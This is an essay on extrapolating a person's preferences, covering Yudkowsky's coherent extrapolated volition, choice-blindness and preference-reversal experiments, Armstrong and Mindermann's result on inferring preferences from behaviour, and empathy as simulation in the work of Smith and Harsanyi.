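# Extrapolating a person's preferences: empathy, idealisation and the test of correctness

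## What it means to extrapolate someone's wishes

To extrapolate a person's preferences is to work out what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer or understood themselves better. This can differ from what they say they want and from what they choose. People often do this for one another, for instance when they order for a friend who is late to a restaurant. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to define what is good for a person, and since 2004 some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed it as a goal for very capable machines. It is still disputed whether any such procedure can capture what a person really wants, and what would make an extrapolation correct.

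The standard small example comes from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred faces two closed boxes, A and B, and exactly one of them holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. The person he asks knows that it is in B.

Handing over box A does exactly what Fred asked. Yudkowsky's intuition, which most readers will share, is that it doesn't help him, and he states the trouble in four ways:

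1. Fred is disappointed when he opens A, and would have been happier opening B.
2. One can predict that if Fred takes A he will look back and wish he had taken B, while if he takes B he will be satisfied.
3. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond". He asked for A only because he guessed that A was that box.
4. If Fred had known which box contains the diamond, he would have chosen B.

All four complaints favour box B, so Yudkowsky doesn't need to pick one as the real complaint, and he doesn't. But they are different claims, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose box A holds a glass imitation so good that Fred will never find out. He isn't disappointed and never looks back with regret, so complaints 1 and 2 no longer apply. Complaints 3 and 4 still apply, because he wanted a diamond but has a piece of glass, and he would have chosen otherwise had he known.

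Complaints 3 and 4 are also distinct, as some everyday cases from the philosopher Loeb (1995) illustrate. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison, not water. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses that desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who would like to quit and become a lifeguard wants this less on learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. The first two cases fit complaint 3 well enough, since in both somebody wanted one thing and mistook another for it. The lifeguard case fits it badly, because the philosopher wanted to be a lifeguard, rather than wanting the better-paid job and mistaking lifeguarding for it, and a new fact weakened that desire.

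Loeb groups the three cases because in each one the later desire looks like progress over the earlier one, and the fuller information seems responsible for the progress. That is plausible for all three, but the helper's task differs. In the diamond case the helper only has to see what Fred already wants and correct how he pursues it, while in the lifeguard case the helper has to predict how a want would change and then treat the changed want as the better guide. Most of the disagreement about extrapolation concerns cases like the lifeguard's.

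### Reports, choices and volitions

People use "what Fred wants" to mean several things, which the box case helps to separate. Fred's *preference report* is what he says he wants, which is box A. His *choice* is what he picks given his beliefs at the time, which is also A. Reports and choices usually agree, but they can differ. Fred might politely ask for A because he thinks somebody else really wants B, then take B when nobody is looking.

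Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he reaches for box A. As Yudkowsky notes, volition can't be observed directly, so anyone who wants to act on Fred's has to construct it by some procedure from what they know about him. The result is an *extrapolated preference*. Some authors use an asterisk to distinguish extrapolated preferences from ordinary ones. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited, Fred wants box A and wants* box B.

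A person's volition is distinct from their extrapolated preference, because an extrapolated preference is whatever a procedure produces, and the procedure can be bad. Yudkowsky points out that anyone could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" (a dynamic is his term for the procedure) to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. That process would produce an extrapolated preference for Fred that had nothing to do with his volition.

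In the case of a diamond in a box, it is fairly clear what the procedure should return. In harder cases, the target is the person's *considered wish*, which is what they would want after adequate reflection, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as adequate.

A second example comes from Arbital. A friend asks you to fetch some orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade there. You imagine that your friend would want the lemonade if they knew what you now know, so you bring that.

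This looks like the box case, but it is harder in one respect. Fred said he wants a diamond, which is all the helper needed from him, since the helper knows where it is. The friend has given a report about orange juice but hasn't made a choice. They haven't said whether they prefer lemonade to water, or to being left alone. The helper has to infer that from what they remember about the friend, or from a general idea of what people who ask for orange juice tend to like. The helper also can't fall back on the literal request, since there is no juice to bring.

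In a variant on the same page, the refrigerator does hold orange juice, but the juice is poisonous. The page adds in brackets that the person who asked is not trying to poison themselves. The helper needs this fact as well as the fact about the juice to conclude that it should refuse. People assume it so automatically that they rarely notice doing so, but a machine would need some source for it.

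### A schema for extrapolation

Asked how one extrapolates what a person would think if they knew more, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of the individual mind and a set of "upgrades" to it. One inserts new knowledge, or has the modelled person sit down and think for a year, or watches what their opinion would be after another fifty years of growing up. He never wrote this as a formula, but it has a simple shape:

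E(M, C, q)

Here M is a model of the person, covering their beliefs, their wants, how they reason, and whatever else bears on the answer. C is an ordered list of changes c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. The procedure applies them to M one after another, so the changed person is cₙ(…c₂(c₁(M))…). It then asks the changed person the question q. The value of E is the range of answers they might give, with probabilities where these can be estimated.

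In the box example, M includes Fred's desire for the diamond, his belief that it is in box A, and the fact that he asks for whichever box he believes it is in. C changes only the belief, replacing "the diamond is in A" with "the diamond is in B". The question q is "Which box do you want?" The range of answers narrows to box B, with practical certainty. If C is empty, the procedure returns Fred's actual decision, box A.

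The refrigerator case gives a wider range of answers. M now has to include how the friend feels about other drinks, and C adds the news that there is lemonade but no orange juice. If q is "What should I bring you?", the answer might be lemonade with a probability of 70%, water with 20% and nothing with 10%. These figures are invented, but some such spread is realistic. The wording of q also matters, because anyone polite is likely to say yes to "Would lemonade do?"

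Yudkowsky insists that the output is a spread of possibilities and that there may be no definite answer even in principle, since people's later opinions depend partly on unpredictable things. He keeps the changes in order because it makes no sense to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser until "wiser" has been defined. You can, however, ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then use that answer in the next round.

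Writing out the procedure helps to locate mistakes. If the friend can't stand lemonade, the fault is in M. The potted plant is the extreme case of a bad M. If the helper adds "sugary drinks are bad for you, and you ought to care" to the list of changes, the fault is in C, because the first half may be a fact the friend lacks, but the second half is the helper's opinion about what the friend should value.

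The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people skip the extrapolation and just say "Fred wants box B". Yudkowsky then gives a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the (imaginary) Islets of Langerhans, where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and q is "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?" A Friendly AI is one built to be good for people. C now has to include years of education, new skills, and moral questions that Fred doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognise any of those Freds as himself.

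Still, today's Fred has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips. So an extrapolation can confidently rule out some answers even when it can't find the full one, though this is much less than writing the code on Fred's behalf.

E's answer does not settle what the helper should do. A helper who knows that Fred's volition is for box B could advise him to change his request, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his own mistake so that he learns to be more careful. Yudkowsky's list also includes destroying box A with a flamethrower. All of these options take Fred's volition into account, but they treat him very differently.

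There are two broad ways to fill in the schema. One is *empathy*, which here means modelling another person's thoughts and feelings from the inside, as when you imagine being your friend on the sofa and hearing that the juice has run out. Empathy is mainly a way of getting M right. It differs from caring about the person, since a swindler can be very good at it.

*Idealisation* means changing the modelled person for the better, for example by adding knowledge or removing reasoning errors. It mainly concerns C, and it needs a standard for which changes count as improvements.

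### Where the idea came from

The idealising half is the older one in philosophy. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick tried to define a person's good in terms of what that person desires. He observed that actual desires won't do, because some kinds of conduct damage the desires themselves. A man may come to want his lesser good more than his greater one, and live until death "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better. He is like Fred with the glass diamond, but for a lifetime. Complaints 1 and 2 don't apply to him, because he is never disappointed and never regrets anything.

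To meet the objection, Sidgwick considered a definition by extrapolation, on which a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. In the schema, C consists of complete foresight and the power to picture what one foresees. Sidgwick himself remarked that this definition is elaborate.

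Rosati (1995) traces the idea from Sidgwick to the twentieth-century philosophers John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Railton asked what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want. Rosati named these views "Ideal Advisor" theories, since each takes the wishes of an improved version of a person as the standard of what is good for the person as they are. On her account, their apparent attraction is that they make very different lives comparable, because someone who knew what it would be like to live each life would come to prefer one, or several equally. She adds that the standard could make lives comparable even if nobody can use it to choose between them.

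That last concession may be harmless in a definition of a person's good, but it would defeat Yudkowsky's purpose. He wanted to know what a superintelligent machine should be trying to do, and he distrusted every short list of moral principles that programmers might write down, because the programmers could be wrong and would have left no way to correct the error. He proposed that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This requires a procedure that someone can run, or at least approximate, starting from real people and their confusions.

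He offered it as provisional, and said in the essay that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. Arbital keeps extrapolated volition as an ideal but advises against it as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. One reason, which bears directly on C, is that even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden.

The word "coherent" in Yudkowsky's title refers to how the machine combines the extrapolated volitions of many people. He defines coherence as strong agreement among individual volitions that are fairly settled, with no strong disagreement against it. This differs from a majority vote, since a firm wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want* not to be turned into paperclips but not agree on pizza toppings, in which case the machine should prevent the paperclips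 and leave the pizza alone. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, raises the same problem for moral philosophy. If moral facts depend on what a community of ideal advisors would prefer, we need a way to combine the advisors' rankings when they differ. The LessWrong wiki's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people often use the phrase for the idealised wishes of a single person, as Habryka (2026) does in the title *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. The wiki page also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that by "coherent" he meant that a machine should act only on the consistent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the whole would be consistent. Combining people's volitions requires extrapolating each person's first, which is the subject of the following sections.

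## Working out what a person's reports and choices show

Extrapolating a person's wishes requires a model of that person, built mostly by asking them what they want or watching what they choose. Their answers and choices are indirect evidence of their wishes. When Fred says "box A", his answer is evidence that he wants whatever he thinks is in A, that he thinks the diamond is there, that he understood the question, and that he has no reason to hide the answer. A helper who already knows that Fred wants the diamond can work out from his request where he thinks it is, but the request alone isn't enough to work out either his wish or his belief.

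If you doubt that Fred meant "A", you can check his report by asking him again. You can't check an extrapolation this way, because it is a claim about what Fred would want if he were different in some way. When the change is small, you can sometimes make it and then ask. For example, you can tell Fred where the diamond is, or tell your friend on the sofa that there is only lemonade. But you can't give a hunter-gatherer fifty more years of growing up and then ask him what he wants.

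Asking again also has limits, because it shows only that an answer is stable. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1984, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous" (quoted in Muehlhauser and Helm 2012, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*). He thought it was tempting to believe instead that you know what you would like and just can't express it clearly enough. If Minsky is right, people asked what they want sometimes make up the answer as they speak. Psychologists have found people doing this in two quite different ways.

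### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he had hidden a second photograph behind each visible one and used a card trick to make the person pick up the face they had just turned down.

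People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. How alike the two faces looked made no difference. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more, but they still caught at most 27% of the swaps at the time, even when the faces were very different. When the experimenters then described such a trick to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% were confident they would have spotted it.

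The explanations matter more here than the detection rates. Raters who didn't know which trials were swaps found the reasons people gave after a swap as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave when there was no swap. Some people mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reason for their choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde said it was for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as her smile when the substituted face was solemn, so some memory of the real choice survived.

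Later experiments have found the effect again, but detection rates vary. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Singaporean participants who did a similar task on a computer noticed 16.9% of the swaps at once. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that people caught 107 of 264 changes (40.5%) to their own ratings of how sympathetic they found something. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants who had to identify a person, as a witness does, caught 18.9% of the changes at once but 60.9% by the end of the interview.

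Psychologists disagree about whether the others fail to notice. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that his interviews confirmed that the effect was real and that people weren't just afraid to say that something odd was going on. But Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report the swap more often when the experimenter seems unreliable, which suggests that some of them normally give him the benefit of the doubt. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they said anything, and concluded that people detect the swap but hesitate to mention it. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have seen the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them.

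The outcome of this argument hardly matters to someone building a model of a person. A participant who noticed the swap and politely went along with it still gave a fluent, confident reason for a choice they hadn't made, and the raters couldn't tell it from a real one.

The trick shows that people make up reasons, which is less serious than making up preferences. Their first choice may still have been good evidence of which face they liked. But explaining a choice can change the preference itself. In the Singaporean experiment, people who had explained a choice came to prefer the face they believed they had chosen, even when it was not the one they had picked. The change lasted for minutes and was gone days or weeks later. If you ask somebody again too soon, their answer may reflect the effect of having been asked the first time.

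### Preferring one bet and pricing the other higher

A sharper doubt about preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

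In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet of each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, although you would expect them to ask more for the bet they would rather play.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people reason differently about the two questions. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for everything else, usually by too little. This inflates the price they give the long shot, with its $16 prize. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

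Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the students' contradictory answers. They supposed that each student truly prefers the safe bet with some probability p, the same in both tasks, and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. They could then calculate p(1 − p) from how often each combination of answers occurred, without knowing how often students slip. It came to 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in their three experiments. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no amount of slipping explains the results. Indifference doesn't explain them either, because the students said they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

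In the third experiment, fourteen students played the bets for real money, and made every choice and set every price three times. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. Repeating either question would not have revealed the conflict, because he always ranked the safe bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when pricing.

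Of the eleven students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed them how she could keep taking their points. With the prices above, she would sell the student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he says he would rather play, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bets and 150 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. The last two refused to change their answers and insisted that these were how they truly felt.

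These interviews are close to a real extrapolation. When someone's preferences are inconsistent, one option Arbital suggests is to work out what they would ask for if they knew what a preference reversal is and that they had one. The experimenters taught students this, and nine of eleven revised something. But the experimenter pushed harder the longer a student held out, so some of the nine may have yielded to pressure without being persuaded by the argument. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains the matter, Arbital advises falling back on something simpler, such as what the person picks when all the options are in front of them.

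In *Response-induced reversals of preference in gambling* (1972), the same two psychologists moved the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players bet their own money. When players had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they still priced the other one higher 81% of the time (185 of 229). The experiment also gave evidence against one explanation of the earlier results, that people overprice long shots because they enjoy gambling and don't want to sell. Players were asked how much they would pay to get out of losing bets. A love of gambling would make them pay less, but they offered too much to escape the bets with the big losses, and their prices again conflicted with their choices.

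The effect extends beyond money to moral judgments. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) had 500 people judge pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for the patient's quality of life. People gave more weight to effectiveness when they filled in a value that would make the two treatments equally good than when they chose between them or rated them. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), which reports an earlier set of experiments, concludes that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment, to suit the task.

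In the schema, this means that q, the question, matters more than it seemed to. For these bets, "Which would you rather have?" and "What is it worth to you?" are not two ways of reading the same wish, although they look like it. The student may have no preference between the bets apart from what each question brings out. I would not extend this to every wish. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets to pay almost the same on average, which leaves a lot of room for the question to affect the answer, whereas Fred would want the diamond however anyone asked him.

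### Reading wishes from choices

Economists have traditionally ignored unreliable preference reports and relied on choices instead. They call what a person reports their *stated preference*, and what one can infer from the person's choices, assuming they choose rationally, their *revealed preference*. People usually have to give something up when they choose, so they have less reason to make a choice out of politeness or to look good.

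The casino results show that this cure is incomplete. The players' prices and choices both cost them money, yet the two were still inconsistent. Fred, too, is completely sincere when he reaches for box A. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that revealed preference is often a good enough approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal needn't have wanted to fail. They add that a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then sees them buy the product may naively conclude that they really like it.

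So the observer has to work out two things at once: what the person wants, and how well their choices serve what they want. Suppose a woman picks cake over salad 7 times in 10. A common model of imperfect choice puts the probability like this:

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more she wants cake than salad, and β is how closely her choices follow her wants. If β is large, she nearly always takes what she wants more. If β is zero, she might as well toss a coin, and if it is negative, she tends to take what she wants less. A probability of 0.7 requires βΔ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the product matters, so all of these fit equally well:

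| β | Δ | Her wishes | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She mildly prefers cake, and sometimes picks salad by mistake | Cake, though little depends on it |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She wants cake badly, but chooses almost at random | Cake, and it is worth some trouble |
| −1 | −0.85 | She mildly prefers salad, and usually picks the wrong dish | Salad |

Watching her for longer doesn't show which row is correct. If she takes cake 700 times in 1,000, the observer can estimate the product more precisely, at 0.85, but all three rows still fit.

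The difference between the first two rows matters more in some situations than in others. If β is the same for everything she does, multiplying all her wants by ten and dividing β by ten does no harm, because the order of her preferences stays the same. But β might vary. Suppose she also picks tea over coffee 9 times in 10, which makes β times the strength of that preference about 2.2. If β is 1 for both drinks and dessert, she cares more about the tea than about the cake. If she is tired by the time dessert arrives, and β is 1 for drinks but 0.1 for dessert, she cares almost four times as much about the cake. A friend who can do her only one of the two favours needs to know which of these cases is true.

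The third row is worse because it reverses the answer. Many people trying to eat less sugar would recognise its story.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer could not tell the rows apart however many different situations they saw the woman in. They assume the observer knows the person's full *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. They then ask which combinations of a *reward function* (what she wants, as a number for each action in each situation) and a *planner* (a rule that turns wants into behaviour, including all her biases) would produce that policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, a combination fits when p(R) = π.

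Any reward function R is compatible with a person's behaviour π, because R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever R is. This proof also covers what she says, since talking is behaviour. Adding her reports to her choices therefore gives the observer a longer record of behaviour but doesn't narrow down which reward function is hers.

By itself this needn't worry anyone much. Countless silly theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually throw them out for being more complicated than the sensible one. The surprising part of the paper is the argument that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour already contains the behaviour, because one gets it by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter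 than the shortest description of what she does. Three silly explanations come very close to that minimum:

- She wants nothing at all, and this is just how she behaves.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does in each situation, and fails perfectly.

A preference for simple explanations would favour the silly ones, because each adds only a line or two to the description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation has to add much more. For instance, it would have to cover the experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and state how large that bias is, who has it, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

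Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove this last step. They call their argument mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as "take the largest" or "reverse the sign" are easy to write.

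A second result, which should trouble a helper more, is that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. This result doesn't need the conjecture. If we take the most sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, reverse every want, and add a planner that reverses the wants again before acting on them, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. The new explanation is longer by a couple of minus signs at most. This extends the third row of the cake table to a whole life.

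### What has to come from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who uses behaviour to infer what people want has to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that nobody can know what people want, and the assumptions can come from several sources.

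The most direct approach is to assume something about the form of human error. Assuming that β is positive already rules out the third row. Much of the work on learning rewards from behaviour starts with this assumption and treats mistakes as noise that averages out. But people's mistakes often don't average out. A dieter who gives in to cake 7 times in 10 will look like someone who likes cake, and observing more meals will strengthen that impression. Other researchers, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, therefore include specific biases in the model, such as short-sighted planning or an excessive pull towards immediate rewards, and infer the biases and preferences together.

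That helps if the list of biases is right. Suppose the woman orders salad whenever she orders a day ahead, and cake whenever she orders at the table. A model with a bias towards immediate rewards implies that she wants salad and gives in to temptation. But she might equally want cake, and order salad ahead because she enjoys feeling virtuous when dinner is a day away. The pattern shows that she is inconsistent, but to call one order the mistake, the modeller also needs a view about which one reflects what she really wants.

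We could ask her to look back over her ten meals and say which choices were mistakes. If she says that most of the cakes were, the third row looks more plausible. But this assumes that her verdicts reflect what she wants better than her choices do, and she may call the cake a mistake only because dieters are supposed to. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that such verdicts shift. People disagree about which answer to a well-known gambling puzzle is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can alter how people assess their own values. People also miss some of their own biases. Among the students with the reversed bets, for example, six saw a problem quickly, three saw it only after a demonstration, and two never did.

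Still, people who change their minds after an argument may have learned something, and a verdict that survives several arguments is better evidence than a first reaction. The evidence is a reason not to treat a person's first answer as final, but it doesn't show that their judgment is worthless. It would be strange to model a person's wishes while ignoring what that person thinks went wrong.

You can also try to learn a person's errors from data. If you know what they want in one situation, you can work out how their choices there depart from it, and use that to infer what they want in situations where you don't know. For example, the woman might take $5 over $3 nine times in ten. If you assume that she wants the extra $2, β is about 1.1 per dollar. If you also assume that β is the same at dinner, she prefers cake to salad by about 77 cents' worth.

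The inference depends on both assumptions. The first is safe enough for money, but for most of life it is what the observer was trying to find out. The second is doubtful because Lichtenstein and Slovic found that students treated the same bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a variant, which they call a promising first try, that starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. This variant also assumes that the person's real way of planning is near the starting point.

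A more distant possibility is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker and deciding whether to call or fold against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to seduce him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She calls. Either she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would win, or she wants Bob to win and judged from his confident manner that he would. Her action is the same in both cases, although her wants are opposite. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which it was, if they knew which part of it stood for the cards and which for Bob's behaviour. Identifying those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

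In practice Alice's friends would probably know. The proof applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people guess at one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by watching behaviour. An obvious possible source is that each friend has a mind much like Alice's and can ask, "What would make me call?"

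## Extrapolating by empathy

A friend who asks "What would make me call?" can imagine holding Alice's cards and see what she feels inclined to do, without needing a theory of poker players. Philosophers call this *simulation*, and the view that people largely understand one another this way is the *simulation theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed it independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman was another early and influential defender.

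As a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Pretend to have the other person's beliefs and wants wherever they differ from your own.
2. Let your own decision-making work on them as usual, but "off-line", so that it ends in a decision you don't carry out.
3. Take that decision as your prediction of theirs.

To predict what Fred will do, you pretend to believe that the diamond is in box A. If you already want a diamond, as he does, you don't have to pretend to want one. You then find yourself reaching for A, and predict that Fred will too. Step 1 takes no work when you are already in the other person's situation, such as when a tornado is approaching both of you and you have both heard the siren.

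Small children seem to skip step 1 even when they need it. In many experiments, younger children predict what someone will do without allowing for that person's false belief. Such a child would expect Fred to go to box B, because the diamond is there. This is a bad prediction, although box B is the one Fred really wants.

The rival view, the *theory theory*, is that people predict one another using general, mostly unspoken knowledge about minds. To predict Fred, you would apply a principle such as "someone who wants a thing and believes it is in a certain box will ask for that box, unless they have a stronger reason not to". The encyclopedia entry gives a similar principle for a person who has lost a credit card, which needs clauses about what the person believes, what they don't believe and what they would mind more. To predict what you would do about your own lost card, you imagine the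 gap in your wallet and think of ringing the bank, without consulting any such principle. Simulation theorists argue that you can predict someone else in the same way, which would make the stored principles unnecessary.

Simulation also provides part of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from observation, the planner that turns wants into behaviour. When you simulate Alice, you use your own planner in place of hers, without needing to know how it works. If irrelevant numbers raise the prices you name just as they raise hers, you will reproduce her mistake even if you have never heard of the bias. But this assumes that the two planners are alike. Simulation also doesn't reveal what Alice wants, so unless you supply her wants, it will use yours.

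Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of the theory, pointed out that people who lack certain psychological information sometimes predict others wrongly. They took this as a sign that people aren't simulating, since a simulation shouldn't depend on what one knows about psychology. The reversed bets look like a good example, since many readers will have expected the students to ask more for the bet they would rather play, even though they might well have treated the bets as the students did. It is unclear how strong this objection is, though, because these readers may have simulated the wrong situation, picturing the two bets side by side instead of pricing one of them alone an hour later.

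Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, suspected that simulation is theory in disguise. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what you will do when the wind blows, your answer depends on what you know about bridges. This is true of bridges, but Goldman's distinction between "process-driven" and "theory-driven" prediction offers a reply in the case of minds. Your own mind can stand in for another without your knowing how either works, as long as they are similar enough. But minds are similar only to a degree. Alice's friend can safely rely on that similarity, while predicting what the hunter-gatherer Fred would want after fifty more years of growing up may depend more on theory, as it does with the bridge.

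Heal herself reserves simulation mainly for thoughts that connect rationally, such as beliefs, desires and the actions they support. To predict how three nights without sleep will affect Alice's poker, you would probably do better to use general knowledge about tired people than to pretend to be tired.

Goldman and Gordon disagree about step 3. Goldman thinks you must recognise the state you have produced in yourself, for example as a wish for tea, before you can attribute it to someone else. Gordon thinks you can skip the classification and speak for the other person, as a child says "I want this one" without reflecting that it has a desire. On either account, if you forget to set aside a wish of your own, you will attribute it to the other person.

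### Wine or tea

Suppose you want to bring a friend a drink. These are the ratings that each of you would give out of 10:

| | Wine | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| You | 8 | 3 |
| Your friend | 1 | 6 |

If you imagine yourself at her kitchen table after her long day, you will want wine by 8 to 3. If you imagine being her, with her tastes, you will want tea by 6 to 1. People call both "putting yourself in her shoes", but the first is a bad way to choose presents for anyone whose tastes differ from yours.

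Most real attempts probably fall between the two. Suppose that in what you imagine, your own ratings get a weight of w and hers get 1 − w. Wine then scores 8w + (1 − w), which is 1 + 7w, and tea scores 3w + 6(1 − w), which is 6 − 3w. Wine scores higher if w is more than one half. So you can bring the right drink even if your own taste gets nearly half the weight, but only because she dislikes wine so much. If she had rated wine 5, it would score higher whenever w was more than one sixth. Psychologists have measured how well people set their own views aside.

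Adam Smith described both exercises in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). His opening chapter explains how we feel for a man on the rack. We can't sense what he suffers, so we imagine ourselves enduring the same torments. This sounds like imagining yourself in his place, and it leaves Smith open to the charge that sympathy is selfish, since the spectator seems to be upset about his own imagined pain. Smith answers the charge in a later chapter, *Of Those Systems Which Deduce the Principle of Approbation from Self-Love*. When he condoles with you on the death of your only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really you, rather than what he would suffer if he had a son who died but kept his own character and profession. He writes, "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." He adds that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth,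 although he can't conceive of suffering her pains in his own person.

Smith's instruction gives you a goal but not the information you need to reach it. If you change everything about yourself to match your friend, what you would feel is just what she feels, which is what you were trying to find out. You need evidence for the 1 and the 6, perhaps from having seen her leave her wine and refill the teapot. Imagining being her therefore relies on the same reports and choices as any other model of her, with all their defects.

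From the 1950s on, the economist John Harsanyi turned this exercise into a kind of preference. While an ordinary preference compares situations, an *extended preference* compares pairs, each made up of a situation and the person you would be in it, tastes included. For example, (tea, her) means drinking tea as your friend, with her liking for it. If you respect her tastes, your extended preference between (tea, her) and (wine, her) matches her own preference between tea and wine. Harsanyi added that you can also compare (tea, her) with (wine, you).

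You need such comparisons when two people's wishes conflict. Suppose you and your friend have to share either a bottle of wine or a pot of tea. The ratings add up to 8 + 1 = 9 for wine and 3 + 6 = 9 for tea, a tie. But it is a real tie only if her points are worth as much as yours. If she is sparing with high marks, so that each of her points is worth 1.2 of yours, tea wins by 10.2 to 9.2. Harsanyi hoped to find this ratio by asking whether you would rather be yourself with the wine or her with the tea.

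You and she might answer that differently. Harsanyi argued that fully informed people would agree, because tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and the same causes would give anyone the same tastes. The philosopher John Broome objected that a cause of your preferences is not the same as something you prefer. You might both know exactly how her upbringing led her to love tea and still disagree about which of you it would be better to be. The objection seems right to me, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to weigh people's wishes against each other. It doesn't affect someone who is only choosing a present, because they need only the second row of the table.

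Now suppose the tea contains St John's wort, a herb that can weaken many medicines, including one your friend takes, and she doesn't know about it. If you imagine being her exactly as she is, you will still choose tea. If you imagine being her but knowing about the herb, her rating for this tea might fall from 6 to 0, and wine would win by 1 to 0. Imagining yourself in her place gives wine with or without this fact, so the worse method now agrees with the better one by luck.

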